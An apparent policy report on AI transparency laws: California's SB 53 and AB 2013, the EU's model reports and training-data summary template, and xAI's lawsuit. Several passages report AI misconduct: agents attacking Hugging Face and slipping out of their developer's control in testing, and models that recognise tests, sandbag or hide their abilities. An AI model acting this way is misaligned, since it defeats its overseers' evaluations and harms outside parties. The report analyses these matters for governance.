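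The act therefore mainly requires developers to publish information. It requires testing only through the safety framework, which large developers must write, publish and follow. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has reached them. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that the act prescribes no standards or methods but requires a company to follow the ones it chooses. For example, a developer must run a virology test before each release only if it has committed to doing so in its framework.

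A developer can also change the commitments in its framework. It has 30 days after an important change to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change, so it could drop a test, release a model and disclose this a month later.

SB 53 does not require outside testing. A developer has to disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but it could lawfully report that it involved none.

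SB 53 settles some of the arguments of 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that British parliamentarians had asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. SB 53 defines it as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company would now find it hard to delay a report by calling a widely available model experimental. OpenAI could also no longer decide for itself whether a model like GPT-4.1 is at the frontier, because that depends on the computing power used in training. Outsiders can rarely check that figure, however. The developer's own framework determines when a modified model needs a new report.

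A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large one may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A company that tested ten versions of a model and published only the most reassuring score might break this rule even if that score was accurate, but readers would have no way of knowing about the other nine scores.

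Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The act does not assign anyone to compare the two versions.

A model that a company uses only internally needs no public report, only the confidential risk summaries that go to the state's emergency office.

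### The EU model report

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models agree to send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models before putting it on the EU market. The report describes the model, gives the reasons for releasing it, and documents the company's risk assessment and safeguards. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which can help an expert interpret the scores. Companies publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California's disclosures, in contrast, go to the public.

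| Duty | California (SB 53) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the results of one's own tests | Yes, in summary | Full report to the AI Office; a public summary only where necessary |
| Run specified tests | Only the tests promised in the developer's own framework | Must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, but there is no fixed list of tests |
| Let outsiders test and publish | No | Outside evaluation is normally required, with exceptions; no duty to let the evaluators publish |

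The exceptions in the last row cover a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe and a company that has looked for a qualified evaluator but found none.

An official at the AI Office can therefore learn more about a model than a reader in California, and can ask for further evidence. But customers, insurers and independent scientists have to rely on officials to notice any problem. The AI Office's small evaluation unit would have to read every report closely to make up for the lack of outside readers.

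### Who checks the results

Most criticism of SB 53 concerns verification. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that the act provides "disclosure of intent" but that catastrophic risks call for verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

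California has since begun to build a system of AI auditors through two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, which became law in September 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as creating a state-recognised framework for AI audits, including independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that assess AI systems. Connecticut and Virginia already had such laws. Recognised auditors could make a company's test results more credible, but SB 53 as enacted, unlike the Illinois law, does not require a frontier developer to hire one.

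Government testers have the expertise to check results but often cannot publish them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test some models before release, by agreement with the developers. They publish some findings, but others appear only as a passage in the developer's system card. Singer and Phillips-Robins cite results published by CAISI as evidence that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far easier to hijack than similar American ones. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download the company's models.

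Qualified people are also scarce. After working on the Carnegie study of SB 53 by Ziosi and others, one contributor joined the California emergency office that receives developers' reports, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI.

### The first year of frameworks

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with the act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI models; and loss of control. Anthropic said much of the framework continued what it had done since 2023, and argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning such practices when competition grew.

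Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026. A review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed stronger security measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers but found the new section on governance thin. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the new legal requirements. The document is both OpenAI's safety framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps under the EU code.

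The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks by July, as legal deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", and that some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

The timing suggests that the laws encouraged companies to write more down, but it is harder to show that they changed what companies test. Brookings, a think tank, judged that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claimed to do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes this to politics, since the state bills that mirrored industry practice passed and the more demanding ones failed. A system card from 2025 could often have served as a transparency report in 2026 with few changes. The main differences are that companies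 now have a deadline for publishing the card and can be fined if it is misleading.

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their older voluntary policies alongside the documents they wrote for regulators. Breaking a voluntary policy does not by itself break the duty to follow a framework, so a company can set itself higher standards in the voluntary policy without risking a fine for missing them.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

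On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity under its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and that the company called its approach precautionary.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The group argued that, because of the high rating, the framework committed OpenAI to adding safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have added them before the release.

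OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the system card. It had no definitive test of such autonomy, but the model had not shown it in substitute tests, and internal experts agreed.

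Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed.

The group could make its case because OpenAI had published both the promise and an account of the release. If a court had agreed with the group, good faith might not have protected OpenAI, because the act's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, not failures to follow the framework. But the court would have had to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote and could rewrite. Companies that want to avoid such disputes have a reason to write vague frameworks, because it is easier to prove that a company ignored a numerical threshold than that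 its safeguards were not "appropriate".

Frameworks can still affect what a company does. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company said it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. However, OpenAI had adopted thresholds before SB 53, and its agents had attacked Hugging Face only a month before the announcement.

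In November, California sued OpenAI over that attack under older laws. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, though the two totals may use different definitions.

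### What a useful test result would include

SB 53 requires a summary of results but does not define a good one. A group of researchers had proposed a more exact standard a month before the act passed. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria fall into six groups:

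- **Relevance:** the danger the test relates to, the score that would raise or remove concern, and a sample question with an answer
- **Construction:** the number and format of the questions, and how the testers graded the answers
- **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and how the testers tried to draw out its abilities
- **Performance:** the scores, their margin of error and the number of runs
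- **Baseline:** the scores of human experts, or another suitable comparison
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, how long reviewers had before release, and any notable disagreement among them

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had helped write the standard, then applied it to system cards from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). They gave credit for meeting a criterion fully or partly. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's card for o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. None of the three gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a specific result that would have overturned its conclusions. The cards were published before the standard and were among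 the most detailed then available.

The version of a test that a developer uses can affect whether a new model appears to have improved. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, measures how well a model can find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59%, the same as its earlier model o1, which suggested no improvement. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio recommends a much harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been unable to measure further improvement.

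| STREAM criterion | OpenAI's report of the virology result |
|---|---|
| Format of the questions | Given |
| Departures from the recommended method, and their effect | Not given, but SecureBio had not yet published the method |
| Human scores for comparison | Given |
| Margin of error | Not given |
| Sample question and answer | Not given |
| Full account of elicitation | Not given |

Reporting the margin of error would also have helped. On a test with 300 questions, a score near 59% could easily be five or six points too high or too low by chance. A two-point gap between models would therefore mean very little, but the nine-point gap on the harder version is probably real.

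A transparency report stating only that both models scored 59% would probably satisfy SB 53. The statement would be true but would lead readers to underestimate o3. The act encourages developers to match industry best practice but does not require it, so a regulator who wants comparable results would need to make something like STREAM compulsory.

### Objections to publishing capability results

Detailed results could help people who want to misuse a model. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that SB 53's reports could expose vulnerabilities as well as trade secrets. Publishing a sample question about weapons might be dangerous, but publishing the number of questions or the margin of error would not help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute,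 and publish that body's statement about them. SB 53 lets developers redact such details but does not require them to obtain an independent statement.

Tests also go out of date. A law that named a particular benchmark might still require it years after every model had reached the maximum score, which is a good reason not to write tests into a statute. But when each company chooses its own tests, nobody can compare the results. A reporting standard avoids part of this problem, because a requirement to report the margin of error will be just as useful for next year's test. An agency could also keep a short list of required tests and revise it every year.

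If developers publish their test questions, the answers may end up in a model's training data and raise its score without improving its abilities. STREAM limits this problem by requiring only one sample question, so developers can keep the rest of the test private. For dangerous capabilities, a misleadingly low score is more worrying, because a model trained to refuse the test's questions can score poorly and still have the knowledge. To address this, STREAM requires developers to state which safeguards were active during the test.

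A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model could learn similar behaviour without any engineer intending it. Testers can respond much as those researchers did, by making tests resemble real work and comparing the results with records of actual use. Better reporting cannot fix a test that the model has recognised, and McCaslin and colleagues make clear that STREAM is for assessing the report rather than the test.

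The last objection is that companies will test less if they have to publish the results. SB 53 limits this for large developers by requiring them to have and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. They can still choose a few undemanding tests, however, and smaller frontier developers do not have to publish any risk results. The EU's duty to evaluate models addresses this objection better, because a company that runs no tests breaks the law. California could get a similar effect by requiring a minimum set of tests, so that a missing result would count against the company.

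## The EU's public summary of training data

The EU AI Act also requires companies to describe their training data, about which they have been especially secretive. Under Article 53(1)(d), every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including those that give their models away, must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content using a template from the AI Office. This requirement covers far more companies than the rules on systemic risk. California has a similar law, which xAI has challenged in court.

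The summary is meant to help people, above all copyright holders, exercise their legal rights. But under the Act's preamble, it should also protect trade secrets and be "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed". The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out how companies should reconcile these aims.

### The template, field by field

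| Field | What the provider must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | Names, contact details, any earlier model it modified, date of EU release | Nothing significant |
| Size | One of three ranges for each type of data, such as text or video | Exact size and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones; a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
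| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for what types of data | Who the rightsholders are |
| Other private datasets | Names of those already publicly known; a general description of the rest | Names that are not public |
| Scraped websites | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, kinds of site, most-scraped domains | Individual pages and works; other domains |
| User data | Whether it used people's chats or data from its other products, and which products | Any detail about individual users |
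| Synthetic data | Which models on the market generated it; some information about other models | How much there was |
| Other sources | A description, for example of books it scanned | Titles |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | Technical details of its filters |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. The size ranges are wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so one model in that range could have 10,000 times as much training text as another.

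The summary covers all stages of training. It does not have to cover material that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from it. Providers must publish the summary by the day they release the model in the EU. If further training makes it out of date, they must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

### A crawl of one million domains

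A provider that scrapes the web must list the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

| | Large company | Small or medium-sized company |
|---|---|---|
| Domains to name from a crawl of 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Domains to name from a crawl of 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Domains left out of the larger crawl | 900,000 | 999,000 |
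| Share of the larger crawl's content that the named domains supply | About 84% | About 52% |

The last row assumes that the second-largest site supplies half as much content as the largest, the third-largest a third as much, and so on. If the web is roughly that uneven, the list would cover most of the scraped material but omit most of the publishers.

Neither kind of company would have to name a local news site that ranked 300,000th in the larger crawl, so the site's owner would learn almost nothing from not finding it on the list. If an owner thought there was a 50% chance that a large company had scraped their site, and the site was as likely as any other to make the top 10%, not finding it should lower that estimate only to about 47%. A small site is less likely to make the top 10%, so the estimate should barely change.

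The news site's articles might also have entered the training data through Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. The template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so a provider that uses it does not have to list the domains inside it. The Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

The owner of a listed site would learn that the company had trained on some of its content, which crawler the company used and roughly when, but not which articles it took. A writer who publishes on a shared platform might find only the platform's name, and a novelist whose book had been copied by a pirate site would have to recognise that site's name.

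The rule is also unclear. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that companies did not know whether to apply the 10% to each type of data or to all of it together. If a company measured all its data together by file size, video sites could displace newspapers from the list.

### From five summaries to eighty

The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. For models released before then, providers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries. The AI Office could not enforce the duty for the first year, and the largest companies mostly ignored it.

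*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search found only five summaries by January 12, 2026, none of them from a major provider. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none.

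Many summaries then appeared shortly before enforcement began on August 2, 2026. OpenAI dated the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) July 29 and the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) July 30. By August 7 the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the January study's authors work, had found 39 summaries. By early December it had found 80 and listed another 46 models that seemed to need a summary.

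This is some of the clearest evidence in any of these cases that a penalty changes what companies disclose. The duty was the same in March as in August, and the main legal change was that the AI Office could impose fines in August. Press attention and new model releases probably also contributed, but they don't explain why OpenAI finished two overdue summaries in the last week of July.

In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using 242 questions covering matters such as completeness and ease of access. Of the 64 summaries it had graded by December, only ten received an A or B on both measures. Those ten came from smaller or public-interest developers, such as the Swiss AI Initiative, Hugging Face and the French company Pleias. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft scored above C+ on either measure.

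The best grades partly reflect how those developers built their models. The Swiss AI Initiative reports that it used public datasets and ran no crawler of its own, and the image company Bria reports that it trained one of its models only on commercially licensed pictures. Developers can more easily be open about data that is unlikely to get them sued. However, a lack of resources can't explain the large companies' low grades, because Domyn, a much smaller company, earned a B+ on both measures for its *Summary of training data* (2026), published in March.

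The count of missing summaries is less certain than the grades, because one summary may cover several related models. The lab lists the summary for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, as missing. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, which might also cover Sol if Sol is a version of Luna with little new training data.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote

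The three largest American developers left out much of the information requested in the template. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 each name a single public dataset. Google names none in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family.

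| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Pro family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of summary | September 2, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | July 2, 2026 |
| Release in the EU | September 3, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | November 2025 |
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None |
| Crawlers | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | A link to a list |
| Scraped domains named | None | None | None |

In the field for domain names, all three companies described kinds of website instead of listing domains. OpenAI mentioned patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services, among others. Anthropic also said that its data included "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net", which cover much of the internet. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found in August that no provider had named the websites it crawled.

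Some of OpenAI's answers are unclear. The template has yes and no boxes for whether a company has licences from rightsholders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and explained that its broad partnerships may include access to private archives. It also gave March 2013 as the approximate start of its crawled data, more than two years before OpenAI existed, but did not explain who collected the earliest material. It denied using people's interactions with "the AI model" for training, but then confirmed using ChatGPT conversations. Both answers could be true if the first refers only to Astra, which had not yet been released, but someone who read only the first could wrongly conclude that OpenAI did not train on users' conversations.

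Other parts are more informative. Anthropic disclosed that some of its data came from "acquired physical texts", and that it may train on its own employees' use of internal models. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the lab's detailed scores, gives Anthropic 90% for the transparency of its section on data processing, but 36% for the section on public datasets.

The AI Office sent formal requests for information in August that covered copyright as well as security, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office is also examining the summaries, but it had announced no fine over them by early December. It may check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but the Act doesn't expect it to check whether the company used a particular book or article.

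### Who could use the information

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, if they have lawful access to the works and the owner has not opted out. Website owners often opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists pages that crawlers should not visit. A publisher who wants to sell a licence or sue therefore needs to know whether a company used its work, and whether the company did so despite an opt-out.

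A Hungarian publisher's case against Google shows what can happen without that information. It is the first case on generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's highest court, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company*. Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the court, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, so he considered the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). His opinion does not bind the court.

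A full list of domains might have supplied the missing evidence, if the publisher's site was large enough to be on it. Szpunar did accept the questions about whether Gemini could retrieve the articles to answer users, because Gemini had presumably done so. But companies may leave this kind of use out of their summaries.

People asserting data-protection rights can learn from the summary which of a company's products supply training data. Google, for example, confirms that it uses chats with its Gemini apps, and Anthropic says it may use chats if the user allows it. The summary doesn't show whether a model learned from a particular message or photograph, so people would still have to ask the company. European data-protection authorities have separately drafted guidance on scraping the web for generative AI (Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026)).

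Researchers want to know whether a model saw a test's questions and answers during training. OpenAI reports that it collected no data for Astra after August 6, 2026, so the data its summary describes could not include a test whose questions first appeared in September. For older tests, researchers would need to know which editions of Common Crawl a company used. The archive's editions are dated and anyone can search them, but the lab found that most providers did not say which ones they used. Finding a question in one of those editions would show only that it might have been in the training data, because companies discard many pages before training.

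Companies that build products on a model can use the summary to check which languages the model covers and whether its maker trains on customers' conversations. They learn little about copyright risk, because an answer such as "publicly available data" covers both works that a company may freely use and works whose owners object.

There is no central register of summaries, so anyone comparing them has to find each one first. An online dataset, *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, now puts companies' answers into a common format. It is an early sign that outsiders will use the information, though it can't clarify answers that companies left vague.

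### Too coarse, or too revealing?

Rightsholders object that the Commission weakened the template to suit developers. The European Federation of Journalists joined media and creative groups in calling for more detail (*European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors*, 2025). Open Future, a think tank that had drafted its own template, complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had replaced exact figures with broad ranges. It later wrote in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that major providers were not meeting even this lower standard. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted for new rules to protect creative works from AI training (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026).

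Developers argue that their training data is a trade secret. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called it one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. A rival could learn a great deal from the exact proportions of code, books and conversation in a successful model's training data, or from how its developer filters out poor material. Companies also spend heavily on data that experts write for them.

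The template already lets companies keep private how they mixed and filtered their data, and developers have the better argument for that secrecy. The dispute is mostly about the list of scraped websites, where rightsholders have the better argument. Website owners can already check their server logs for crawlers that identify themselves, and a list of domain names would not reveal how a company mixed or filtered its data.

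A compulsory lookup service would help small publishers more than a longer list. A site's owner would prove control of the domain, as people already do to use many web tools, and the company would have to state whether it had trained on the site's content and when it collected that content. Competitors could not use the service to reconstruct the full list.

Such a service would not remove the companies' other reason for silence, which is fear of lawsuits. A company that named its sources would give potential plaintiffs, including those outside Europe, grounds to sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and Reddit has sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping its users' comments. The AI Accountability Lab found in August that none of the data sources involved in current lawsuits appeared in the summaries.

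The threat of a fine may not outweigh the risk of copyright claims. The maximum fine for a company with annual turnover of €5 billion is €150 million. If naming its sources would expose the company to €400 million in copyright claims, even a certain fine would cost less. The AI Office can also order a company to correct its summary, so paying the fine would not entitle it to withhold its sources. However, a long dispute over what counts as "sufficiently detailed" would still delay the claims.

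Vague wording also protects companies, as it does in their safety frameworks. Anthropic wrote that its crawler obeys robots.txt "where appropriate", so a publisher who caught the crawler ignoring the file would first have to argue that obeying it was appropriate.

### Licences, opt-outs and records

The increase in published summaries is well documented, but any effect on how companies obtain or use data is not. The lab's studies assess documents and do not measure what companies do. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that data transparency policies often miss their aims because policymakers pay too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective.

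OpenAI and other developers were already signing licences with news publishers in 2023, well before the template existed. More licensing since then could reflect lawsuits or a need for better data. A fair test of the summaries' effect would compare the number and value of licences before and after they appeared, but this is difficult because the template lets companies omit the licensors' names.

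OpenAI and Google already let websites refuse AI training before 2025, so a summary that describes those controls doesn't show that the law produced them. Publishers could check the companies' statements against their own server records to see whether crawlers obey opt-outs. Developers are still resisting some proposed ways of opting out. Wham (2026), writing for a technology industry group in *Copyright & AI*, warned the Commission against requiring flawed mechanisms and preferred international standards.

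The template could improve record-keeping, because a company can't rank the domains it used without knowing how much data it took from each. No large developer has yet published a ranking that shows it keeps such records. For models released before August 2025, providers may leave gaps if they no longer have the information or could recover it only with disproportionate effort, but they must explain each gap. The explanations are due by August 2027 and may show how carefully companies recorded their sources before the law applied.

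## California's AB 2013 and the xAI lawsuit

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required AI developers to publish a summary of their training data since January 1, 2026. Its requirements are much less detailed than the EU's template and easier to satisfy with general statements. Even so, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued the state three days before the act took effect. The lawsuit is the main test so far of how much an American state can make an AI company disclose.

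### Twelve items and no penalty

According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), AB 2013 applies to individuals, companies and government agencies that build or substantially modify a generative AI system for Californians to use. The law sets no minimum size and has no general exemption for models that anyone can download, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). A small company that fine-tunes someone else's model may therefore have to publish a summary of training data. SB 53, by contrast, covers only developers of the very largest models.

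Under the California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 3111*, a developer must post the information on its own website before it releases a system or a substantial modification, whether or not users pay. The duty reaches back to systems released since January 1, 2022, which includes every version of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The "high-level summary" must address 12 items:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
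2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a range or an estimate
4. the types of data points
5. whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers
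9. whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

A developer can answer about half of these with little more than yes or no. The act exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body.

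AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. That law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how a court counted violations. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the act.

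### What the companies posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. Anthropic's statement is longer. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston says it may be the best of the group but thinks it still falls short of what the law requires.

| Required item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
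|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers | Mainly the public internet and data from third parties |
| Number of data points | "trillions of tokens" | "billions of tokens" |
| Copyright | Some data "may be protected by copyright" | Some data may be covered by other people's rights |
| When collected | From about 2018, and continuing | Varies by model; see the system card |
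| When first used | 2021 | Not given |

AB 2013 allows developers to give a range for dataset size, but "billions" has no upper limit. Johnston notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, which is 15,000 billion. Anthropic refers to its system cards, but Johnston found no collection period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. This omission is harder to defend than a vague answer, because the act specifically requires the collection dates.

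On copyright, both companies wrote "may" about something they must know, and Anthropic had already settled with authors over pirated books.

The companies' later EU summaries suggest that what they disclosed depended heavily on the questions they had to answer. Johnston found no mention of scanned books in Anthropic's California statement, although the company had begun buying and scanning books on a large scale in 2024. Its EU summary does mention physical texts. OpenAI stated in California that it began collecting data in about 2018, but its EU summary gives 2013 as the date of its earliest crawled data. Both dates could be right if someone else collected the older material.

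xAI's California statement also lists only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. The company calls it a precaution that reveals no trade secrets.

It is unclear whether such general statements comply, because the act does not define "high-level summary". Goodwin (2026) expected many other developers to base their summaries on OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The two companies' summaries could become the accepted standard unless the attorney general objects.

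### The trade-secret claim

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets and therefore property. For example, it said, every developer building a legal model might think of using court websites, but one that found a less obvious source would have an advantage until its rivals learned of it.

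The leading precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the federal Environmental Protection Agency research data to sell pesticides, and later objected when a new law let the agency disclose it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that disclosing them destroys the owner's right. But disclosure was a taking only if the company could reasonably have expected secrecy when it submitted the data. Monsanto could expect that for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when a statute promised confidentiality, but not for data submitted before or after.

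xAI began developing models in spring 2023, before a legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024 and the governor signed it that September. The company could not have known about the act when it assembled the data for Grok-1, released in November 2023, but it did know when it released Grok-4 in July 2025. Its claim is therefore strongest for its oldest models, whose data is probably the least useful to competitors now.

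xAI argued that forced disclosure is always a taking because it ends a company's right to keep others out. Alternatively, it asked the court to weigh the economic harm, the company's expectations and the nature of the state's action. It cited a 2002 appeals court decision against a Massachusetts law on disclosing cigarette ingredients. It also objected that AB 2013 gives companies no way to mark information as confidential.

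On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the act for xAI while the case continued. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. The company had acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap, and it had not alleged that its own were unique or that its cleaning methods were unusual. xAI could still give those details in a confidential court filing.

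Competitors' vague statements also weaken xAI's case. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepts them, xAI will struggle to show that complying means giving away secrets. The claim about dataset size looks especially weak because xAI (2026) disclosed in an EU summary that it trained Grok 4.5 on more than 10 trillion text tokens, and AB 2013 doesn't require a more precise figure.

### The free-speech claim

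The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, which can extend to statements of fact. Courts use three main tests for laws that compel speech, and the choice of test often determines the outcome.

| Test | Typical use | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate the content of speech | A compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances, without going further than necessary |
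| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services | A reasonable connection to the state's interest, without an undue burden |

In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they would still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require such ads to mention the court costs.

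xAI relied on two defeats for California. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a requirement that pregnancy centres opposed to abortion post notices about free or low-cost abortions. The notices described the state's services rather than the centres' own, on a very controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny to a law on social media companies. They had to report to the attorney general how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, and the state would publish the reports.

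xAI argued that AB 2013 similarly forces it to convey a message against its will, and that the state wanted to expose biased data and so influence models' output. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that Bernal found no such aim in the act's text. The phrase about biased data that xAI quoted came from a labour group that supported the bill.

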